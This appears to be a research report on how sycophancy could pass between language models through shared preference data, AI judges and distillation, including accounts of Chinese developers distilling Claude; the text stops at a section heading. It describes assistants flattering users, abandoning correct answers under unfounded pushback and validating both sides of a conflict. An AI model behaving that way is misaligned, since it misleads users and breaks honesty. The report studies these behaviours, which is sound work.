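# How shared preference data, AI judges and distillation spread sycophancy across AI models

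## What sycophancy is and how it could pass between models

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. In a typical exchange, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Although the user had given no evidence, GPT-4 apologized for its supposed error and changed its answer to India, citing data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

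*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from three competing companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. The paper pointed to human preferences as an explanation. Assistants learn partly from people's judgments of their answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so every company that trains on such judgments could arrive at sycophancy separately. Another explanation is that sycophancy passes between models because developers train them on the same collections of judged answers, use the same AI models to grade them, or have them copy the answers of one another's models.

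The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If sycophancy spreads through a few common sources, cleaning those sources would improve many models at once, but if it comes from a general human preference for agreement, every developer would have to address it separately.

### The forms it takes

Giving way on facts, as in the rice exchange, is the form of sycophancy that researchers have studied most. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 44 of them dealt with this form. Assistants can give way even when the user doesn't push. Sharma and colleagues attributed famous poems to the wrong poet and asked assistants to analyze them. The assistants often accepted the wrong name, for instance discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's, even though they could name the true author when asked directly.

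Other forms of sycophancy involve no factual error. A model may match the user's opinion on a political or moral question that has no settled answer. It may also praise the user or the user's work more than either deserves. Sharma and colleagues tested this by asking for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes adding that the user had written it, liked it or disliked it. The comments changed with the user's stated feelings even though the text was the same.

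Social sycophancy is the broadest form. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect that image without endorsing any particular statement, by validating the user's feelings, hedging where the situation calls for plain advice, or accepting the user's framing of a problem. In one example, a user writes of a former partner, "I still believe he was my soulmate." A reply that admires the depth of the connection protects the user's face, while a more candid one adds that people tend to romanticize the idea of a soulmate.

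Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but individual experts differed widely when they rated particular behaviours. They mostly accepted that sycophancy includes flattery and favouring the user's opinions, whether openly or through selective framing. Their ratings for softening criticism or deferring through tone were close to neutral. The forms may also have different causes inside the model. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement and praise were separable in a model's internal representations, so researchers could increase or reduce one without the other. Proof that one form passes between models is therefore weak evidence that the others do.

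### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with the user is often correct, so agreement alone doesn't identify sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a quarrel from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In the original post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". Readers sided with the daughter. The researchers then had a model retell the quarrel from the mother's side, with her asking whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid. "You are not at fault" is the right answer only for the daughter. GPT-4o gave it to both, and either reply, read alone, could pass for an honest opinion. Google's Gemini gave it only to the daughter.

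Facts work the same way. A model that has made a mistake should change its answer when the user objects.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something the user has claimed, wants or believes about themselves when it should have corrected, qualified or resisted it. The paper's automated grader first labels the validity of each of the user's claims, for example as valid, unsupported, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the model's response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the response only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a separate error. On 299 test cases, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged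 inappropriate agreement where the human majority did not, so the absolute rates of inappropriate agreement it produces are probably somewhat high.

This distinction greatly complicates the question of shared training data. If an audit finds that the preferred answers in a dataset agree with the user more often than the rejected ones, that may only mean that the users were often right.

### Four measures

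The flip rate is the share of correctly answered questions on which a model switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compute it from 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that every model in their study initially answers correctly. They follow each answer with one of eleven objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake.", and average over all eleven. Starting from correct answers excludes cases where the model corrects its own mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, find that flip rates generally mix these corrections with cases where the model gives in to the user.

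The wording of the objection also affects how often models flip. Huang and Zhang tested eleven leading models with objections that asserted the opposite answer and with objections that only expressed doubt, and the models ranked in almost unrelated orders under the two. Blank and colleagues, working with smaller open models, found the order mostly unchanged when the objection named a specific wrong answer, although every model gave way more often. A difference in flip rate between two models is most reliable when it holds across several wordings.

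The SycEval test (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the model's answers, this time to mathematical and medical questions. The rebuttals come in four strengths, starting with a flat contradiction and adding in turn a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. A change from wrong to right counts as "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong as "regressive", and the overall rate includes both. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that this total treats a justified correction as a failure. Only the regressive rate fits the idea of inappropriate agreement. Small details of SycEval's templates also affect the results. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit, found that the position of a formatting instruction in the prompt changes how often models give way.

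The standard test for sycophancy about opinions comes from Perez and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reuses the test and describes its prompts as a first-person biography that includes an opinion on politics, philosophy or language-technology research, followed by a question with two options. The score is the share of answers that side with the user. A model that ignored the biography would still score about 50% if the two opinions were equally common among the biographies, so only the excess over 50% is good evidence of sycophancy.

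The ELEPHANT test covers social sycophancy with 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers judged the poster to be in the wrong, 3,777 statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and 1,591 two-sided conflicts like the one between mother and daughter. GPT-4o grades whether each response validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues then subtract the rate at which human respondents did the same, so a score of zero means the model is as affirming as people are. The doubtful statements have no human replies, so for those they subtract 50%. For the conflicts, the score is the share in which the model tells both sides they are not in the wrong. Yang and colleagues report ELEPHANT rates without subtracting the human baseline, so their figures are on a different scale from those of Cheng and colleagues.

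These tests can give very different results for the same company's models. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Part of the gap may come from the versions tested, which were Gemini 1.5 Pro in SycEval and Gemini 1.5 Flash in ELEPHANT. But the tests also measure different skills. A developer can train a model to resist a rebuttal about algebra without training it to tell a user that he behaved badly, or the reverse.

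### Where shared material enters training

Most developers now build an assistant in roughly the same sequence of stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers to instructions.

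Preference optimization comes next. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer is better. Developers can train a reward model on many such pairs to predict which answer a judge would prefer, then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Many developers add a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. These checks don't measure whether an answer pleases anyone, so this stage offers little direct reward for flattery, though it may not remove flattery the model has already learned.

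Material from outside a company can enter this sequence through three channels. One is reused preference data, which enters at preference optimization. Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, but developers can reuse public collections such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. Any bias towards agreement in such a collection can pass to every model trained on it.

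AI judges are mostly used at the same stage. A language model replaces the human rater and picks the better of two answers, or scores single answers against a written list of criteria called a rubric. If a widely used judge treats "supportive" as meaning "agrees with the user", it could push every model it grades toward agreeing with users, without any developer intending it.

Distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, gives sycophancy more points of entry than the other channels. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a stronger model may write the example answers that the student imitates. During preference optimization, other models may write the chosen responses, the rejected responses or both, and the student learns how the two writers differ. According to Blank and colleagues, sycophancy can pass between models this way even when no single training example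 looks sycophantic.

OLMo 3, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, combines these channels. Blank and colleagues report that its preference data includes 125,000 pairs in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so OLMo 3 learned partly from a Chinese company's models. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1, from the American competitor OpenAI, judged responses from a pool of 23 openly available models.

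Closed companies disclose much less. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. The post describes supervised fine-tuning on answers "written by humans or existing models", followed by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. OpenAI did not name the existing models, which may have been its own. The withdrawn update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

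Some influences on sycophancy lie outside the three channels. Developers pre-train on overlapping public text, so models could resemble each other before fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues argue that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT. Other influences act only once the model is in use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile before a question increases inappropriate agreement without further training.

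### Three claims inside one thesis

The idea that shared training history spreads sycophancy combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The least disputed is that nominally independent models share sources. Public training reports and dataset descriptions document this for open models, but the record for closed models has large gaps.

The claim that those sources carry sycophancy needs its own evidence. Two models could share a million examples and learn only good grammar from them. The evidence has to show that datasets reward inappropriate agreement, that judges favour it, or that student models acquire it from their teachers. The effect also has to be large enough to matter next to everything else in training.

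The hardest claim to establish is that shared training sources, more than shared human taste, explain why so many models are sycophantic. Even clear laboratory evidence that sycophancy passes between models would not settle this, because a developer that started afresh with its own raters might have ended up with an equally sycophantic model. Expert opinion fits either explanation. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of experts agreed that learning from preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. A better test is whether models with a common training lineage are more alike in their sycophancy than unrelated models are.

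Reusing human judgments makes it harder to tell whether models became sycophantic because they shared a data source or because people tend to prefer agreement. A public collection such as HH-RLHF is both a shared source and a record of human taste, so if two models learn from it to agree with users, either explanation could hold, unless fresh judgments from other people would have taught them something different.

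## Preference datasets and AI judges that many models share

Anthropic released the preference dataset HH-RLHF in 2022, and by the summer of 2023 Meta had trained its own assistant partly on it. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which means training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Since then, some open developers have stopped reusing human judgments and have had OpenAI's models judge answers instead, or have used no judge.

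### Human judgments

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and saw two possible answers at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they chose the more helpful answer. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. Nearly all the answers came from versions of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter language model. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

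Anthropic recruited workers through the job platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and at one point roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. The company let workers decide what "helpful" meant and screened them for writing ability rather than judgment. Its researchers later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. Raters who don't check facts will probably also miss some answers that go along with a user's mistake. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the ELEPHANT test, found that preference datasets reward socially sycophantic answers.

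Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 partly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. The available data included 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. Meta started training the reward models on public datasets while its own annotators were still working, and kept that data because it did no visible harm and might make the models harder to exploit. The safety model trained on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The helpfulness model, which probably matters more for flattery, trained on all of Meta's own helpfulness judgments but only a sample of the public data.

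Researchers have also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, though not always on the same parts of it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) started from Meta's Llama 2 and used about 170,000 comparisons covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used only the harmlessness comparisons. Two models trained on HH-RLHF may therefore have few training examples in common, or none.

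On Chatbot Arena, a website from the research group LMSYS, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. For a study of reward models, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) selected LMSYS's published votes, HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF because all four were so common in earlier research. LMSYS has also published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations, but the Allen Institute kept it out of the training data for Tülu 3, its open assistant. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), 46.5% of the prompts in AlpacaEval, a common chat benchmark, overlapped with the collection. Training on the collection would have exposed a model to many of the test questions.

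PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has more international raters. About 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. The Allen Institute does not list PRISM among the preference data for Tülu 3 or OLMo 3.

### GPT-4 as the rater

To avoid the cost of human raters, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to judge answers. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 chat models. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written scale and giving reasons. The 255,864 graded answers, some of them GPT-4's own, yield about 340,000 preference pairs.

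Cui and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to train UltraRM, a reward model built on Llama 2. Its main version also learned from human judgments, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, so it shares data with the reward models behind Meta's own assistant. A version trained only on GPT-4's scores still agreed with people's preferences about 67% of the time, on average across four datasets of human judgments. GPT-4's scores evidently reflect a good deal of human taste, so the influence of a shared AI judge is as hard to separate from that taste as the influence of a shared set of human judgments.

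### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and its preference stage follows the UltraFeedback procedure with newer models. For each prompt, the team picked four models at random to write answers. The pool held 22 outside models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral. For some prompts, Tülu 3 itself wrote one of the answers. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities used in UltraFeedback. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and the team picked the rejected response at random from the lower-scoring ones.

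The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 trained on 271,409 preference pairs, and GPT-4o judged nearly all of them. The main exception is a set of 19,890 pairs that teach the model to follow precise instructions. These pairs need no judge because the rejected answer breaks one of the user's constraints.

For 41,635 of the pairs, the team took only the prompts from UltraFeedback and replaced the answers and ratings. In its experiments, models trained on the new data performed better than those trained on the original datasets. Reusing only the prompts carries over the topics that users ask about, but not GPT-4's old ratings.

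The choice of judge made little difference to the team's benchmark scores. The team had five models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta, label the answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. GPT-4o's labels produced the highest score, followed by those of Meta's largest model at 57.2, and the team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast. Many developers weigh the same factors, so they could end up with the same judge without coordinating. The benchmarks covered areas such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, but none tested for sycophancy, so the five judges may still differ in how much they favour agreement.

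### OLMo 3

The Allen Institute's next major recipe relies less on a judge. OLMo 3 Instruct, the chat version, trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains how the team decided to draw most of them in equal parts from GPT-4.1's judgments and from the two Qwen models.

The team first updated the older procedure by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and refreshing the pool of answering models. A test model trained on the new data averaged 55.4 on the team's benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 it reached with the institute's previous data. The team suspected that the new answers were all too good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected responses. It then always included some answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected response, and the average rose to 57.4.

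The Qwen pairs follow a method called delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's and needs no judge. The idea is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when imitating the better one no longer helps. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 performed worse when the team kept training it to imitate Qwen3-32B. Delta-learning pairs alone brought the test model to 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-judged pairs brought it to 60.4. Developers thus have a practical reason to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses. A wider gap in quality may also widen the gap in other traits, which can include sycophancy, according to Blank and colleagues.

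The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations, the setting in which researchers measure flip rates. The team extended prompts from Tülu 3's preference data into synthetic conversations and varied only the last answer within each pair. In some pairs GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and GPT-3.5 the rejected one, and in others one of the two Qwen models wrote the chosen answer and the other the rejected one.

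The team also found a bias in its own data. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them, so both methods favoured length. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. This is a documented case of a judge's preference getting into training data. The developers could correct it because length is easy to count, but inappropriate agreement is much harder to measure.

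OLMo 3's training uses an AI judge again in the final reinforcement learning stage, where the judge scores answers to general chat prompts and programs check other tasks.

The 200,000 preference pairs for Think, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, all come from the two Qwen models. Other developers can download this data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model whose developers used the set that the Allen Institute had prepared for its 7-billion-parameter Think model. They took the prompts, the answers and the way the answers were paired, whereas Tülu 3's developers took only prompts from UltraFeedback.

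### Where the recipes overlap

| Model | Preference data | Judge | Teacher (writer of the answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reward models | Meta's own comparisons, HH-RLHF and other public sets | Mostly human raters, including Anthropic's crowdworkers | Llama 2 and, in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's models |
| UltraRM | UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (helpfulness) and two other public sets | GPT-4 and human raters | 17 models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard; Anthropic's models in HH-RLHF |
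| Tülu 3 | New pairs, partly on UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4o | 22 outside models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, plus Tülu 3 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | New pairs, partly on UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 prompts | GPT-4.1 for about half, none for the rest | 23 open models for the judged pairs; mainly two Qwen3 models for the rest |
| OLMo 3 Think | New pairs, partly on UltraFeedback prompts | None | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B |
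| Instella-MoE | OLMo 3 Think's pairs | None | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B |

The reward models for Llama 2 and UltraRM were both trained partly on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences collected from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The preference mixes of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 don't include HH-RLHF, but they overlap with other models' data through OpenAI's judges and Alibaba's answers. If the newer open models share a bias towards agreement that comes from their preference data, it more likely spread through the AI judges and teacher models than through a common set of human verdicts. Some of the overlap between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is unsurprising, because the Allen Institute made both and reused its own prompts.

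### What public records cannot show

These examples show that reuse happens, but not how common it is. Yang and colleagues note that most open models come without detailed training recipes. Developers who publish everything may also be the most likely to build on public data, so their recipes may make reuse look more common than it is.

Published recipes can also be vague about where the data came from. Some developers train on bundles of older datasets, such as PreMix, which contains 528,029 comparisons according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). If a recipe names only the bundle, readers have to work out whose judgments are in it. Even Tülu 3's public data doesn't specify which model wrote each answer, so Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate how sycophantic its teachers were on average.

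Much less is known about the largest commercial developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full recipes for their leading models, so any overlap between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini has to be inferred. These companies may well use public datasets, which are free and which Meta has used. But Meta used them mainly to get started, and a company with its own paid raters and many millions of users has less need of other people's data. The overlap among these companies is probably smaller than among open models, at least for preference data.

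Closed training recipes also limit what researchers can learn about open models. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the supervised fine-tuning data for the models they studied. Those frontier models had already gone through preference training, and the researchers could not trace its influence. Similarly, GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs for OLMo 3, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whose judgments had shaped GPT-4.1.

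## Models trained on other companies' outputs

Several of the best-known open chat models of 2023 were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In March of that year, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. The research group LMSYS, which later opened Chatbot Arena, followed with Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. Because these were ordinary conversations, Vicuna learned directly how ChatGPT talks to people. Other teams soon trained models on GPT-4's answers. The developers openly named OpenAI's models as their source, although OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

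### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Most of the evidence about large commercial developers comes from accusations by their competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts.

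Anthropic matched the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. In some cases other AI companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic described these methods without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also has an interest in the accusation, because it used the disclosure to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But other companies have made similar complaints. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

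Anthropic says the three companies wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools, and it did not list conversational manner among their targets. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If competing developers all pursue the strongest model, they will tend to train on the same one's outputs.

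### Claude as a reward model

In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. Anthropic says this made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on such grades shifts towards the kinds of answers Claude rates highly, without training on any text Claude wrote.

A model that rarely flatters users might still give higher marks to answers that do, so grading could pass on a bias that copying the model's answers would miss. How much this matters depends on the rubric. Agreeing with the user earns nothing if the only criterion is whether a proof is correct, but a criterion such as "helpful" leaves the grader much more room to reward it. Anthropic didn't publish DeepSeek's rubrics or say whether they covered conversation.

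In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo 3, argues that the 150,000 examples in the DeepSeek traffic are barely enough for a serious experiment and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model. He suspects that a small team was responsible. He also thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude graded answers live during a reinforcement learning run, because the requests came through so many scattered accounts.

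DeepSeek's total looks larger next to preference datasets, since HH-RLHF and the set of pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for OLMo 3 are each roughly that size. If most of the exchanges were grades, DeepSeek could have stored them as a dataset of similar size and trained its own reward model on it, without a live connection to Claude. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the exchanges involved grading, and it may have been far fewer.

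Lambert takes the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously. He estimates that their exchanges totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. But he considers volume a crude measure, because a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. In large-scale reinforcement learning, most of the computing also goes into the student's own attempts at each task, which another company's model can't supply.

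### Larger campaigns and real users

Anthropic's later figures are far higher. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The counts below cover different periods, so they aren't a reliable ranking of the companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Uses of Claude, according to Anthropic |
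|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning transcripts, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Coding, agents, replies to Kimi's users |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading, replies to DeepSeek's users |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding, tool use |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Cleaning transcripts, judging outputs |
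| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replaying users' sessions, judging answers |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | Transcripts bought from resellers |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February figure, so Lambert's argument from volume no longer applies to all of the company's use of Claude.

The September cases also involve real users. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar to people who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude. Much of this traffic was coding work, but people argue with coding assistants too. When a programmer insists that a correct fix is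 wrong, Claude may hold firm or give in, and the student model can learn from either response.

Anthropic says three competitors, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, had Claude judge answers.

Distillation can also spread a model's habits through a chain of companies. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning transcripts into supervised fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. OLMo 3 learned from an older generation, Qwen3. A developer that used one of the newer Qwen models as a teacher could give its own model some of Claude's habits without sending Claude a request, and perhaps without knowing where the habits came from.

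The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. The agencies also described a wider set of targeted capabilities. They said DeepSeek had sought help with question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", and that Alibaba had sought customer-service dialogue. These are conversational skills, so the companies may have been more interested in how the models talk to users than Anthropic's account suggests.

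But the advisory is a weak source for details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. The agencies may also have relied partly on information from the American companies, in which case the advisory adds little independent confirmation.

OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The company said it had stopped a campaign that aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning and involved 15,000 suspicious users by late July. It linked a core group of them to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence for the link.

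### The replies

The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the disclosure. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026) when they published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in China's state-run Global Times.

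Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied in July that Fable came out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

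The dates make it implausible that K3 learned mainly from Fable, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs or training on those of earlier Claude versions. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot also fits poorly with the White House's claim, because Anthropic says most of the forwarded requests went to Claude Opus models and doesn't mention Fable.

According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. American developers have done so; OLMo 3, for example, used Qwen. The dispute between the governments is largely about permission, which does not affect what a student model learns from its teacher.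 Alibaba releases its Qwen3 models for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude.

A Just Security article urges the US government to put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on a trade blacklist, and to move on to sanctions if they don't stop training on other companies' outputs. Such penalties would give companies another reason to hide which models they trained on, which may make training lineage harder for the public to trace.

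### How manner could travel with skill

A student model can pick up its teacher's manner even when the developer wants only the teacher's coding ability. Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of the teacher's answer more probable by reducing the sum of −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the student gives to each one. A sentence praising the user's plan counts in this sum just as the code below it does, so the student learns to write such praise too unless the developer removes it from the training data.

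The student has only the teacher's text to learn from. Lambert points out that knowledge distillation in its original sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for competitors to do this. A habit can therefore spread to a competitor's model only if it shows up in the answers the competitor collects, though it may be too faint to notice in any single answer, as Blank and colleagues argue for sycophancy.

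Anthropic's research suggests that student models inherit some traits more readily than others. The company reports that distilling a frontier model can improve a student's abilities even in subjects the collected exchanges barely cover, but that safeguards against misuse don't carry over. If resistance to sycophancy also fails to carry over, a student could end up more sycophantic than its teacher. If sycophancy instead transfers as broadly as abilities do, the student would end up about as sycophantic as its teacher, and a student of an unusually candid teacher might become less sycophantic than it was before.

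Account records aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. They show what a company asked Claude to do, but they are much weaker evidence of how the company used the answers, and no evidence of how its model would have behaved without them. Finding out what student models inherit requires experiments in which researchers choose the teacher and control the rest of the training.

### Chatbot transcripts in pre-training data

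A model can also learn from another company's chatbot even if its developer never chose that chatbot as a teacher. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted their chatbot conversations on forums, journalists have quoted them, and researchers have published large collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Web text collected since about late 2023 contains many of these transcripts, and models pre-trained on it learn from them unless developers filter them out.

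When a developer gives a newly pre-trained model a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, the closest match in the model's training data may be a ChatGPT transcript, so the model continues the conversation in a similar way. If human raters taught ChatGPT to flatter its users in 2022, a model that another company pre-trained two years later could flatter its users before that company had collected any preference judgments.

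A common way to find the cause of sycophancy is to compare a model before and after preference training. This comparison can mislead when the model was trained on another company's outputs. The model might already flatter users about as much as its raters like, so the comparison may show little change. Preference training would then look harmless, even if the sycophancy came from earlier preference training of the other company's model.

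Chatbot transcripts can't explain the earliest cases. All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 were sycophantic, and developers had pre-trained most of them on text from before ChatGPT's release. Even the training text for Anthropic's Claude 2, one of the later models in the group, ended in early 2023, when few transcripts could have reached the web. Those models must have become sycophantic some other way, such as through their own preference training or from human writing.

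The size of the effect is hard to estimate for newer models. The transcripts people post are not a fair sample of chatbot conversations, since users tend to share the impressive, funny or embarrassing ones. A developer can also train a model out of habits it learned from the web. And unlike distillation through fake accounts, collecting transcripts from the web leaves no record of requests to count. The most direct test would be to pre-train two models on the same text, except that only one also gets the transcripts, then give both the same later training and compare how often each gives in to its users.

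## The theory of how a shared reward spreads agreement

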